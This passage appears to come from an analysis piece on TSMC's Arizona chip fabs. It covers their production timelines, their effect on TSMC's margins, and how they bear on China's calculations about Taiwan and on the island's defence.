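The move could also give China a reason to wait. If Beijing expects Americans to care less about Taiwan once the Arizona fabs are finished, it may prefer to act in the 2030s, when American forces would be less likely to intervene. A strategist who reasoned this way might welcome the transfer, whereas Chen Wenling, the Chinese economist who wanted to seize TSMC, wanted to stop it.

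The plants probably won't change either calculation much in the next few years. TSMC announced its first Arizona fab in 2020 and began volume production there more than four years later. It finished the building for its second fab in 2025, but volume production there won't begin until the second half of 2027. At that pace, the fab Trump and Wei started this December would open around 2030 or 2031. Wei says it now takes five to seven years to develop a new generation of chip technology, build the capacity and reach high volume.

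Money is less of an obstacle than time. TSMC expects its overseas fabs to lower its gross margin by two to three percentage points at first and three to four later, but its margin was still 66.4 per cent in the third quarter.

Exaggerated claims about the new American factories may be a more immediate danger than the factories themselves. If American officials talk as though the United States will soon not need Taiwan, Chinese leaders could conclude that the American commitment to the island is fading, even though American AI still depends on it. They might then attack, wrongly expecting the United States to stay out. Publishing accurate figures on how many chips made in Arizona still go to Taiwan for packaging would reduce that risk.

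Feith thinks both American factories and Taiwan's own defence need more investment. Better defences would avoid the trade-off in the debate about the shield, because drones and anti-ship missiles would make an invasion harder wherever TSMC made its chips.
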